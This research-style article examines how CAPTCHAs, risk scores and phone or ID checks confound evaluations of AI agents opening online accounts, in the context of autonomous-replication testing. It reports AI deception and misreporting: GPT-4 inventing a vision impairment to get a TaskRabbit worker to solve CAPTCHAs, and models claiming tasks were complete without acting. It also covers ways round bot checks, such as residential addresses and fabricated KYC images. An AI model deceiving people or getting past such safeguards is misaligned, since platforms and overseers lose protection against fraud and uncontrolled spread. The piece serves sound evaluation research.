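# Anti-bot defenses as confounders in evaluations of AI account creation

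## What a sign-up test involves and where platform checks enter

An account-creation evaluation tests whether an AI agent can register a working account on an online service, such as an email provider, a social network or a company that rents out computers. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act. Given a goal, it reads a web page, clicks or types, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or gives up. The evaluator assigns the agent a sign-up and records whether a usable account exists at the end.

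Most online services run platform checks against automated sign-ups. The term covers any measure a service uses to stop, test or remove automated or fake accounts. The most familiar is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), usually a puzzle with distorted text or a grid of photographs. Other checks run silently, require a phone or a passport, or take effect only after the account exists. An agent can therefore fail because it made a mistake, because the service's defenses stopped it, or because the evaluator did not give it something the service requires, and the recorded outcome is "no account" in all three cases.

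### Why evaluators test for accounts

Much of the interest in sign-up tests comes from research on whether an AI system could keep itself running without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called this "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a pilot study from the non-profit evaluator METR. By their definition, a system has this capability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and replace a failing strategy with another.

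That definition does not mention accounts, but a system would probably need them to do the first two things it lists. In one of the study's tasks, the agent had to place a phone call through Twilio, a service for making calls from software. Two others required renting machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a simulated phishing task required an email account and a debit card. The researchers supplied the accounts for all of these tasks because their agents often failed to open accounts with email providers and similar services. If all twelve tasks in the suite had started with a sign-up, the results would mostly have reflected that failure.

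An email address is useful in itself and for signing up to other services, many of which confirm new users by email. A cloud account supplies computing power, and a payment account lets an agent hold and spend money. A profile on a social or code-hosting site gives the agent a public identity for dealing with people. Accounts can also outlast the run that created them. Scientific American reported that agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had left behind accounts that later agents could reuse.

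AISI treats sign-up as part of replication. Its *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations, divides replication into obtaining model weights, obtaining resources, copying the model onto new machines and keeping access to them. Obtaining resources includes signing up for AWS and passing a "know your customer" (KYC) check, the proof of identity that financial firms demand. AISI argues that a model probably cannot replicate unless it can do all the component tasks, and that even then it might not manage the whole process. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 scored below 5% on 11 of these evaluations, and two models scored above 60% by summer 2025. The report cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions.

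For that argument, the cause of a failure matters a great deal. A failure is some evidence about the model if it could not work out the registration form, but if the service blocked the model, the failure is evidence about the service, which may change its defenses next month while the model stays the same.

### The steps of a sign-up

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to open an account with a large email provider. Few services require every step below, and the order varies.

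The agent first has to find and load the registration page, and the platform can already refuse to serve it at this stage. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a reworked benchmark for web agents, lists Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary among the sites that intermittently show CAPTCHAs or deny access when they suspect automation. Because the blocking is intermittent, the same agent with the same instructions may get through in one run and be blocked in the next.

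The service bases its decision partly on the reputation of the internet address a request comes from, which it rates by origin and past use. Fingerprint, a company that sells visitor identification, lists data-center addresses and the exit points of anonymizing networks among those that services flag. Services may also cap how many accounts a single address can open in a given period. Some agents run in their developer's cloud and others in a user's own browser at home, so two products built on the same model can reach the same page from addresses with different reputations.

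The agent must next fill in the form, which means reading the labels, picking a username that nobody has taken, inventing a password that satisfies the rules, and fixing whatever the page rejects. This tests the agent's skill, but the platform can record how the visitor fills in the form as well as what the visitor enters. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that logged both, and had seven browsing agents and 56 students complete a flight booking, a shopping task and a forum post. Every agent completed every task, but a classifier could tell the agents from the students, and from one another, by their typing, scrolling and mouse movement. None of the three tasks was a sign-up, but a registration form calls for much the same typing and clicking, so an agent can evidently fill one in without an error and still show signs of automation.

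Platforms do not necessarily act on such signs. In the same study, the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that routes traffic between many websites and their visitors, detected only one of the seven agents. An agent's detectability in principle is therefore a poor guide to whether a given site will detect it on the day of a test.

Wang and colleagues also collected hundreds of traits of the browser and the machine, such as plugins, screen resolution and time zone. Together, these traits form a device fingerprint, which a site can use to classify a visitor's browser as likely automated or to recognize a machine that has visited before. Classification worked less well in their data because several agents shared the same browser fingerprint. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, large services commonly use fingerprint signals in the systems that detect automated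 account creation.

Recognizing returning devices creates a separate problem for evaluators. Fingerprint advises its customers to store a device identifier with every new account and count how often it recurs, so that a site can flag, say, the fifth free trial from one machine. An evaluator who wants a reliable success rate will run the same sign-up many times, but runs that share a machine are not independent trials. If five attempts succeed and the next fifteen fail, the agent may have been equally competent in all twenty, and the early successes may have caused the later failures.

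The bot check itself comes before or during submission of the sign-up form. There are two kinds, which platforms often combine. A challenge-based check sets a visible task. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019), a draft from the web standards body W3C, describes all interactive checks as tasks that designers believe are relatively easy for humans and difficult for robots. The agent must solve the task, and the platform decides whether the answer is good enough.

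In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) measured CAPTCHA solving on its own, away from any real service. They built ten families of CAPTCHA, including text to transcribe, sliders to align, icons to click in a set order and scrambled tiles to restore, and tested eight models that were current in the first half of 2026. On uncluttered pages, average success rates ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Results varied about as widely within a single model: GPT-5.4 transcribed the text correctly every time but clicked the icons in the right order only about 25% of the time. A sign-up test might therefore produce very different results for the same model on a site with a text puzzle and a site with an icon puzzle.

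Some of Song and colleagues' tests accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted a plausible way of reaching it, and success rates fell further on these. The researchers did not try to reproduce the rest of a commercial bot-detection system. Their percentages therefore measure only puzzle-solving, and an agent that scored 90% could still be blocked by the other checks that real sites use.

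A score-based check silently rates the visit from browser, network and behavior signals and may show no task. Google's reCAPTCHA moved from puzzles to scores over about a decade. According to Google's announcement of the third version (2018), the original made every user type distorted text into a box, and the second drew on many other signals and made the puzzle secondary. The third shows no puzzle and returns a score. According to Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation, 1.0 means the interaction is very likely good and 0.0 means the visitor is very likely a bot.

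Google supplies the score, and the website's operator decides how to act on it. The default threshold is 0.5, but the operator can change it. A low score at login might trigger a request for a second proof of identity. On a social site, it might quietly limit friend requests or send comments to moderation. Google recommends acting behind the scenes rather than blocking traffic. So an agent with the same score can get an account on one site but not on another. Google also says that scores on a staging site, a private copy used for testing, may differ from those on the live site because the system learns from real traffic. An evaluator who installs the real check on a replica of a sign-up page may therefore get different scores than the live page would give.

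Many services use the score to decide whether to show the visitor a challenge. Turnstile, Cloudflare's CAPTCHA replacement, first runs small background tests of the browser, including computations that the browser completes without the user's help. In the recommended mode, it then shows or withholds a checkbox depending on how risky the visitor seems. An explainer from The Conversation, carried by Telegraph India, describes a general pattern in which visitors who look human may never see an image puzzle and those who look suspicious may get a harder one. Two agents that read images equally well can therefore face different tests on the same page. How suspicious each agent looks is then a confounder, a factor that differs between the agents and also affects the outcome, and its effect on their pass rates will look like a difference in skill.

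If the agent gets past the bot check, the service may email it a confirmation code. An agent that can fill in a form can easily open the message and copy the code, but it needs a mailbox to receive it. The agent may not have one when the account under test is itself an email account.

According to Google's *Verify your account* page, Google sometimes asks people creating an account to enter a code sent to their phone, to make sure that they are not robots, and it limits the number of accounts that each phone number can create. Hurley (2025) reported that Google was moving from texted codes to QR codes, which users would scan with a phone, for new email accounts. Scanning requires a device with a camera instead of access to a phone number, so an evaluation run before and after such a change could show a drop in success even if the agent stayed the same.

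Identity verification requires proof of who the account holder is. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* lists a short selfie video, in which the user follows prompts, and a government document such as a passport or driver's license. Another account holder can also vouch for the user. The platform decides whether a real person is behind the account and whether that person has broken its rules under another account. After two completed but failed selfie attempts, the user must wait 30 days to try again, which alone prevents many repetitions in quick succession.

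Google makes these demands when a user tries to use certain features, and a user who declines keeps the account but not those features. This complicates the last steps of the test, where the agent must sign in and do something with the account, because the platform decides how much the agent may do. An account can exist and accept a password but lack the one function the evaluator wanted it for.

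A platform can also reject an account after sign-up. Some services send doubtful registrations to human reviewers, and some let an account through, monitor its use, and restrict or close it later. A delayed ban adds no step for the agent to complete during registration. Evaluators therefore have to choose a survival window, which is how long an account must remain usable before its creation counts as a success. A test that stops at the welcome screen has a window of zero and cannot detect delayed bans.

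### Abilities and possessions

Some of these checks test an ability, while others test whether the agent has something it needs. Reading a distorted word or clicking icons in order takes ability, so a more capable model will tend to do better. A phone code or a demand for a passport tests what the agent has. So does a check that favors previously used browsers, though less obviously, because the agent either starts with browser state (the cookies, history and signed-in accounts that a browser carries from earlier use) or lacks it. A more capable model started in the same empty browser with no phone will stop at the same point.

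In most tests the evaluator chooses the agent's machine, network, browser and phone number. These choices are as much a part of the experimental set-up as the choice of model. On a site whose only serious check is a texted code, they can move the agent's chance of success from zero to nearly 100%.

A score-based check, however, mixes both kinds, because mouse movement depends on what the agent does and network reputation depends on where someone has installed it. A simulation can also turn one kind into the other. A passport check is meant to test whether the applicant holds a passport, but the KYC task in AISI's benchmark tests image fabrication. It asks the model to produce a selfie and a matching picture of a made-up identity card that will satisfy a simple checking program. All the models failed it in the published results. AISI expected newer image generators to improve the figure substantially,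 though such an improvement would not mean that the model had acquired a document.

A capable enough agent might obtain what it lacks by earning money or persuading a person to help. Researchers on replication worry about this, and AISI wrote that models would face significant barriers to traditional finance "without human enablers". The possibility matters for replication but less for a single sign-up test, because an agent with an hour and a browser window is mostly limited to what the evaluator gave it. A test meant to include acquiring a phone or a helper has to be designed to allow it, and it then covers much more than registration.

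### Four runs with the same result

Four runs of one agent on the same email provider's sign-up page can fail for four different reasons. In the first, the agent keeps clicking the wrong icon in a puzzle until the page locks it out. In the second, it reads the terms of service, concludes that it should not register an account as if it were a person, and stops. In the third, it fills in everything correctly, but the visit scores 0.2, below the site's threshold of 0.5, and the page returns a vague error. In the fourth, the visit scores well, but the page asks for a phone number and the agent has none. All four runs count as failures, so the recorded success rate is 0%.

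Only the wrong click is a failure of task skill, the chance that an agent completes the steps correctly once the platform lets it proceed. The low score and the missing phone affect the admission rate, the share of attempts that the platform checks let through, though the evaluator could have dealt with the missing phone beforehand. The refusal concerns what the agent is willing to do, and evaluators have handled refusals in different ways. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, so their human overseers rewrote refusals into agreement and let the run continue. In one long phishing run they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. AISI saw subtler cases, including models that noticed they were in a simulation and then declined, and models that reported a task as complete without taking any action. An agent's own account of why it stopped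 is therefore weak evidence too.

The evaluator can also cause a failure. In one of the 48 runs by Kinniment and colleagues, a CAPTCHA appeared in the browser and the human overseer closed the session. The agent tried other approaches but did not complete the task, so it is unknown whether it could have solved the CAPTCHA.

Screenshots and a full log will usually reveal a wrong click, a refusal or a missing phone. A low score is harder to identify because reCAPTCHA v3 gives it to the website's operator and doesn't show it to the visitor. To the agent, a rejection based on risk looks much like a server error or a field filled in incorrectly.

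## When a platform check distorts the score and when it belongs to the task

A sign-up test usually reports a single number, end-to-end success: the share of attempts that end in a working account, with every platform check in force. That number is the product of three others:

end-to-end success = task skill × admission rate × survival

If the platform checks admit 80 of 100 attempts, the admission rate is 0.80. If the agent completes every step correctly in 60 of those 80, its task skill is 0.75. If 45 of those 60 accounts still work a month later, one-month survival is also 0.75. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.45, the share of all attempts that produced a lasting account. Each rate covers only the attempts that passed the earlier stages, so a ban three weeks later does not count against task skill.

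Image puzzles need their own scoring rule because solving one takes skill, but the platform decides whether to show it and whether to accept the answer. A sensible rule is to count a wrong answer against task skill and a rejected correct answer against admission. When an agent answers wrongly, however, the evaluator can only guess whether the platform would have admitted it with the right answer.

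No factor can exceed 1, so end-to-end success is never higher than task skill. An agent that opens accounts in 63% of a large number of attempts must complete the steps correctly in at least 63% of the admitted ones. A score of 19% is consistent with any skill level from 19% to 100%, so a low score narrows the range of possible skill much less than a high score does.

### Two invented examples

All the numbers in this table are invented. Survival is 1 throughout, so it drops out of the product.

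| Case | Task skill | Admission rate | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| One line of agents, January | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| The same line, December | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Agent A makes far fewer mistakes than agent B, but B's end-to-end success rate is more than three times as high because A runs from a data-center address that many sites distrust. Ranking the agents by end-to-end success therefore reverses their order of skill. If sites admitted both agents at the same rate, A would score higher. At an admission rate of 0.90, for example, A would score about 0.86 and B would score 0.63.

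In the other pair, a developer improves its agent over a year while platforms tighten their checks. Task skill rises by half, the admission rate halves, and the score falls by a quarter. The score would have improved only if admission had stayed above about 0.53. Someone who saw only the two scores could fairly conclude that the agents had become worse at getting accounts, but not that they had become less capable.

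Reversals like the one between A and B happen in agent testing, though the documented cases come from coding. A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in *SWE-bench Pro*, a software-engineering benchmark, with a standard harness and 55.4% with another. Adding one search component to an otherwise identical harness reversed the order of two other models, MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

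Evaluators can correct for this by logging which attempts the platform admitted and reporting task skill separately, but this takes many attempts. If an evaluator runs agent A 50 times and the platform admits 10 of those runs, 9 correct completions give a 95% confidence interval for A's skill of roughly 60% to 98%, which includes B's true skill of 70%. More runs would narrow the interval, but they are expensive on live platforms. *Broken Gates* (2026), a study of bot defenses on live services, reports modest trial counts because each attempt uses up a real challenge, counts toward the provider's rate limits and costs money. It also reports that score-based checks could not be replayed offline, because the score exists only while a live provider is rating a live session.

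### When the factors do not multiply

The formula is exact when all three factors come from the same set of attempts, because it then counts how many attempts pass each stage. Evaluators may instead want to combine measurements from different sources, such as task skill on a copy of the sign-up page without checks and an admission rate from the live site. Multiplying those two assumes they are independent, meaning that the agent is as skilled in the attempts the platform blocks as in the ones it admits.

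That assumption can fail when sites differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent tries two sites equally often. The first admits every attempt and has a simple form, which the agent completes 90% of the time. The second admits 20% of attempts and has a long form, which the agent completes half the time. Average skill is 70% and average admission is 60%, which multiply to 42%. The agent's actual success rate is 50%, because it succeeds on 90% of attempts at the first site and 10% at the second. Pooling the admitted attempts from both sites gives a task skill of 83%, which multiplied by 60% gives the correct 50%, but the skill figure is high because five out of six admitted attempts were on the site with the simple form.

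Blocking can also be correlated with the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic found a similar pattern outside sign-ups in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), which ran one model with one harness on a fixed set of command-line tasks under six different limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Likewise, if a platform check mostly stopped attempts that were already going wrong, removing it would raise the admission rate a good deal but end-to-end success very little.

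Comparing two agents' skill on their admitted attempts also has a weakness that medical statisticians call truncation by death. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains it with an imaginary trial of knee surgery in which surgery raises the risk of dying within the year. Comparing knee pain among the surviving patients no longer compares similar groups, because whatever helped some surgical patients survive may also affect their pain. Agent A's admitted attempts are like the surviving patients. If A looks obviously automated, the fifth of its attempts that get through will come disproportionately from lenient sites, which may have shorter forms. B gets through nearly everywhere, so its skill figure includes the difficult sites.

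### Four ways a check can affect a comparison

Whether a platform check distorts a comparison depends on why it affected the agents differently. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull et al., 2026), a primer for medical researchers, defines epidemiologists' terms for most of the possible reasons. These terms describe how a third variable relates to an exposure, such as smoking, and an outcome, such as gum disease. In a sign-up test, the exposure is which agent ran, and the outcome is whether a working account exists at the end.

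The date of a test is a confounder because it determines both which agents are available and how strict the platform's checks are. A study that compares last year's runs of last year's agent with this year's runs of this year's agent cannot separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the checks. Differences in browser, network or testing order also confound the comparison when they coincide with differences between agents. Order matters because platforms keep track of earlier visits. *Avenir-Web* (2026), which introduced a web agent and tested it on live sites, reports that repeated visits often got the testers' own addresses flagged. If an evaluator runs agent A all morning and agent B all afternoon from the same address, A's runs affect how the platform treats B. Alternating the agents, with fresh machines and matched addresses, removes most of this confounding.

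Matched conditions do not help when the check is an effect modifier, meaning that its effect differs between agents even when everything else is the same. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, put various defenses on websites they had built and sent six web agents to submit a short form. Every agent got through on the undefended site, and human visitors got through everywhere. With defenses in place, some agents passed every check and others failed particular ones. One agent got past a combination of open-source defenses but failed against a combination built on Cloudflare's products, while another did the reverse, so neither is better at getting admitted in general. When an evaluator ranks agents on a single platform, the choice of platform in effect determines which agent comes first, so such results should be reported site by site.

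*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes a mediator as lying on the causal path from the exposure to the outcome and carrying some of the effect. A platform check is a mediator when the agent's own conduct triggers it. If an agent fills in twelve fields in two seconds without moving the mouse, and the site blocks it for that, the agent caused the block. The behavioral signals that Wang and colleagues recorded could trigger such blocks in ordinary use. Adjusting the scores so that every agent has the same admission rate would then remove a real difference between the agents. Bashir and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of an exposure from the indirect effect that runs through a mediator. A sign-up study could similarly report how much of the gap between two agents comes from mistakes on the form and how much comes from behavior that gets one of them blocked.

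Confounders and mediators can be hard to tell apart because the distinction depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose a developer sells an agent that always runs in the developer's own cloud, from IP addresses with a poor reputation. In a comparison of the underlying language models, the addresses are a confounder, since the same model could run elsewhere. For a customer choosing between finished products, the developer's choice of cloud is part of the product, and the blocks it causes are a mediator. Evaluators can measure the size of the effect by holding the agent fixed and changing only the browser or the check, but they still have to decide which comparison is relevant.

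The remaining possibility is a floor effect, where a check is so strict that every agent scores zero. If a site demands a texted code and none of the agents has a phone, an agent with a task skill of 0.30 and one with 0.95 will tie. Even twenty failures in twenty attempts don't rule out success, since at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. A floor also hides change over time. Agents could improve for two years without scoring any higher on such a site. If the site then dropped its phone requirement, their success rate would jump within a day to match their current skill, and the change in policy would look like a breakthrough in AI.

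### The question a test is meant to answer

Whether these effects are flaws depends on what the score is meant to measure, because a score can mislead about one thing and be accurate about another. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, what was measured was a composite of several abilities, and only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. For composites, they recommend measuring each component separately, and they warn that an unmeasured subtask can confound the result. Their main examples are modest, such as a reasoning test that also requires answers in a strict format. Getting past a bot check is a much larger unmeasured subtask.

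Clinical trials have a method for handling events that interfere with an outcome. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a BMJ primer, explains it as part of defining the estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The primer uses the term "intercurrent event" for something that happens after a trial starts and changes the meaning or existence of the outcome, such as a patient stopping treatment early. It lists five ways to handle such an event. Each answers a different question, and researchers should choose before collecting data. A blocked sign-up attempt is an intercurrent event in much the same sense, and all five ways have a counterpart in evaluations of AI account creation.

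| Strategy in clinical trials | Counterpart in a sign-up test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Record the final result, whatever happened on the way | How often does the agent end up with an account? |
| Composite | Score any block as a failure, even if a retry works | How often does the agent register without a block? |
| While on treatment | Score the agent's progress up to the block | How far does the agent get? |
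| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the block had not occurred | What could the agent do if the platform let it in? |
| Principal stratum | Compare agents only where the platform would admit both | Which agent is more skilled where both get in? |

Most readers of a sign-up test want the answer to one of four questions. One is how skilled the agent is once a platform admits it. This calls for the hypothetical strategy, and Kahan and colleagues insist that researchers who use it say exactly how the event would have been avoided, because different mechanisms lead to different outcomes. The same applies to sign-up tests, where an evaluator could ask the platform to exempt the test from its checks, build a copy of the page without them, or have a person solve the puzzles. Having a person solve them removes puzzle-solving from the agent's test, while an exemption from risk scoring alone might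 leave it in, so two studies of "skill without the defenses" can measure different skills.

An evaluator may also want to know how often the agent succeeds against today's platforms. In that case, the evaluator leaves every check in force and records what happens. The result describes the agent, equipment, sites and month tested, and readers need all of those details to use it.

A third quantity is how often the agent would succeed for a well-resourced operator who can supply phone numbers, home internet addresses and a browser with a plausible history. Task skill is the same as before, but the admission rate is as high as the operator's money can make it. The test's weak point is the choice of budget. Kahan and colleagues advise that a trial meant to reflect routine practice should not give patients a rescue treatment that ordinary hospitals lack. By the same reasoning, a test meant to reflect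 what fraudsters can do should supply only what fraudsters can buy.

The fourth question is whether the agent would try at all. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates capability from propensity. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, "barring unfavorable background conditions", while its propensities are its behavioral tendencies. The three-factor formula leaves out propensity because it counts only attempts. To estimate the chance that an instruction leads to an account, an evaluator has to multiply by a fourth factor, the share of runs in which the agent makes a real attempt. That factor may be quite unstable. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 2.2% under standard conditions, and models with similarly low rates reached as much as 59.3%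 when the researchers added pressure. Opening an account is much milder than the acts in the benchmark, but an agent's willingness to tick "I am not a robot" could also depend on how the instructions describe the job.

Evaluators seldom specify what their published scores are meant to measure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* observes that readers treat a single benchmark score as a property of the model when they compare models, as a sign of the field's progress when they follow trends, and as a property of the whole agent when they decide what to deploy. Readers can also take a sign-up score as a measure of how well platforms keep agents out.

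### Platform checks as noise

The best reason to treat platform checks as noise is that they can change while the agent stays the same. If a service raises its score threshold without announcing it, every agent's end-to-end success will fall, but the drop will not reflect any change in the agents' abilities. Other researchers will also be unable to repeat the original measurement, because the old threshold no longer exists.

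*Emergence WebVoyager* takes this position for web agents in general, arguing that evaluators should minimize the influence of external factors such as CAPTCHAs and outages. It also argues that location, time of day and server changes confound comparisons between runs. It considers it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own, and bases its scoring rules on this view. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on reconstructed older versions of websites, cites interference from anti-bot measures as one reason to avoid the live web and expects those measures to become more restrictive. If they do, the distortion will grow and scores from different years will become harder to compare.

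Safety is also an argument for removing the checks, though the benchmark designers do not make it. An agent's success rate depends on its task skill and on whether it gets past the checks. Task skill is the part that a developer can measure before release and that outsiders cannot remove afterwards. Access can change quickly, for instance when someone with many SIM cards starts using the agent. An evaluator who reports only a 5% success rate on a heavily defended site may be describing an agent that would succeed 90% of the time with a little help.

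### Platform checks as the task

However, it is hard to say what "opening an account" means without the checks. What remains is mostly a form, and tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that forms are easy for current agents. Platforms use the checks to make automated registration hard, so removing them removes the main difficulty of the task. Every agent will soon score near 100% on such a test, which makes the scores as useless for ranking agents as if every agent had scored zero.

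The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and that test environments without defenses would soon be too easy to separate the most capable models. It plans to add defenses. The case for doing the same in sign-up tests is that real platforms' checks affect whether an AI system could spread by itself or a fraudster could use one to register ten thousand profiles. For example, a system with a task skill of 0.95 is no threat on a site that admits nobody, but even a skill of 0.50 is a considerable threat if a site admits everyone and allows unlimited attempts.

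When a platform changes its checks, end-to-end success can fall overnight even though the agent stays the same. The risk falls too, and a measure of risk should reflect that. The objection that scores change with the platform is therefore also weaker here than it first appears.

Both positions are correct about the test their supporters have in mind, and psychometrics has a term for the error each side worries about. *Differential Item Functioning of the Mini-BESTest Balance Measure*, a study of a clinical balance test, describes construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to what the test is meant to measure affects the scores, and construct under-representation, where the test leaves out an essential part of what it is meant to measure. *Validation of the patient activation measure in patients at discharge from hospitals* cites the psychologist Samuel Messick's term for irrelevant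 variance that makes a test harder, construct-irrelevant difficulty. A hidden risk score is construct-irrelevant difficulty if the evaluator wants to know how well an agent follows a multi-step procedure. If the evaluator wants to know whether an agent could acquire an email account this week, leaving out the risk score is construct under-representation.

The disagreement is over what counts as "unfavorable background conditions" in the definition of capability. A server outage clearly counts, and a phone requirement on one site out of fifty probably does too. But if nearly every large email provider required a phone, it would be hard to justify saying that an agent without one "can" open an email account and is merely unlucky. Evaluators should therefore consider how common a check is among the services that matter when they classify it.

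Anthropic's experiment with computing limits suggests that relaxing a single limit can first remove a distortion and then begin to change what the test measures. Up to three times the recommended resources, a larger allowance only prevented accidental crashes. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could use methods that needed more resources than the limits had allowed. The total gain between the strictest limits and none was 6 points. Help with a sign-up probably has a similar range. Giving the agent a residential IP address may only correct for the location of the evaluator's servers, but giving it a person who solves every puzzle changes the task.

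### When the rules of the test change what a score means

That kind of help is a rule the evaluator sets, and such rules can change what a score means as much as a platform can. A score supports a claim about a capability only if the benchmark's protocol keeps that capability necessary for success, a property that *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls protocol validity. In the paper's account, the protocol consists of the environment, the information the agent can reach, the scoring function, and any checks that the agent earned its score in the intended way.

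An audit of 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks used a language model to judge whether a run had exposed a shortcut, whether the agent had used it, and whether the grader had given credit for the result. On *Frontier Science*, a set of science problems, 67.0% of the audited successful runs had such a failure, mostly because the agent had found the paper that a problem came from and copied the solution. Most other benchmarks had far lower rates, and five of the audited sets had no failures. The judge was fairly reliable. When checked against human labels on 53 runs, 94% of the failures it flagged were real, and it missed about a quarter of the real cases. Some of the audited sets contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so the percentages do not show how common the problem is across benchmarks.

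For five cases, the researchers could also measure how much the shortcut raised the score. They subtracted the agent's score without the shortcut from its score with it, and found differences between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, which an agent could receive without trying to cheat.

These scores are all inflated, because an agent could do well without the intended skill. A strict platform check has the opposite effect. An agent still needs the skill to succeed, but it can have the skill and do badly anyway. Shao and colleagues did not study deflated scores, but their subtraction works for them too. In the invented example, Agent A has a task skill of 0.95 and a score of 0.19. If the test claims to measure skill, the distortion is 0.76, as large as in several of the inflated cases they measured.

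An evaluator who tries to correct a deflated score can easily inflate it. Suppose the test software fetches the confirmation code and a staff member solves the puzzle, so the agent only has to type a name and press a button. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found an extreme case of this in a benchmark of tool use with trade data. The harness did so much of the work that a made-up set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. Help with the code and the puzzle is acceptable in a study of form-filling, as long as the report mentions it. In a study of whether an agent can open an account without human assistance, the same help does part of the work being tested.

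## Safety evaluations that supply accounts or simulate the services

Researchers who test for autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to acquire resources and copy itself, have mostly kept their agents away from live sign-up pages. Some give the agent accounts that a person has already opened. Others simulate the service and have the agent register there. Either way, they can measure the skills that come after registration, but they learn little about how well the agent would handle a real platform's checks.

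### The GPT-4 CAPTCHA episode

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a paper that mentioned an early test of this kind, in which the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The test was widely reported, and Vice noted that week that some details were unclear because OpenAI had published only the broad outline. The testers, a group then called ARC Evals and now called METR, later published most of the log. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that people did much of the work.

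The researchers had already set out the plan in the prompt. They told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images or audio, that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service, and that opening a 2Captcha account required solving a CAPTCHA. GPT-4's task was therefore to hire a person to open the account. The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit account, a mailbox, a phone number, a false name and a debit card with $250. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher followed GPT-4's instructions to type and click, described each page to it in text, and interpreted ambiguous commands leniently.

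GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker and sent the email address and password to register with. About 15 minutes after first saying hello, the worker reported that the account was ready. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. Its next step was to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which could not have seen the images either. The researcher replaced this step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 followed the suggestion.

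The worker solved one puzzle from a screenshot, and the site produced a second. The worker then asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should make up an excuse, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle, but it had expired by the time GPT-4 had left a review and a tip and returned to the login page. The researcher then ended the run.

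So a person opened the account, and GPT-4 never got into it. The run was a failure as an account-creation evaluation, even with all the help, but it showed that GPT-4 could manage a hired helper and invent a cover story when the helper became suspicious. It also showed how accounts depend on one another. GPT-4 needed an account to buy CAPTCHA solutions, but opening that account required solving a CAPTCHA. To hire someone to open it, GPT-4 needed a marketplace account, a mailbox and a card.

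ARC Evals deliberately gave this much help to explore abilities just beyond what models could do alone. In its next study, it no longer helped agents that got stuck.

### Supplied accounts in METR's pilot

In that 2023 pilot study, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and ran each on 12 tasks, for 48 runs. Overseers overrode refusals, intercepted messages to outsiders and worked around software faults. Their only other intervention was to close a browsing session when a CAPTCHA appeared.

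The researchers supplied logins for most tasks so that the scores would not all jump at once when agents learned to register accounts. Some tasks did test whether agents could open accounts.

The agents completed their task in 9 of the 48 runs. All four agents found a password on a file system, two made a phone call through Twilio, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the day's most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

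Some agents could not use an account that they already had. Two agents failed the Twilio task, one because it stopped looking for the login after a single guess and the other because it wrongly concluded that the login was invalid. On the AWS tasks, one agent did not save the key to its server, and another wrongly decided that it could not create a key. Agents that delegated work to copies of themselves often did not pass on the login. The best argument for supplying accounts is that a test that ended at the registration page would have missed all these mistakes.

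A supplied account can, however, be better than one the agent would have opened itself. METR's set-up instructions could call for a person to provide a fresh AWS account with the permissions needed to rent machines. An agent that registered on its own would have had to arrange those permissions, and AWS might have restricted what it could rent as a new customer.

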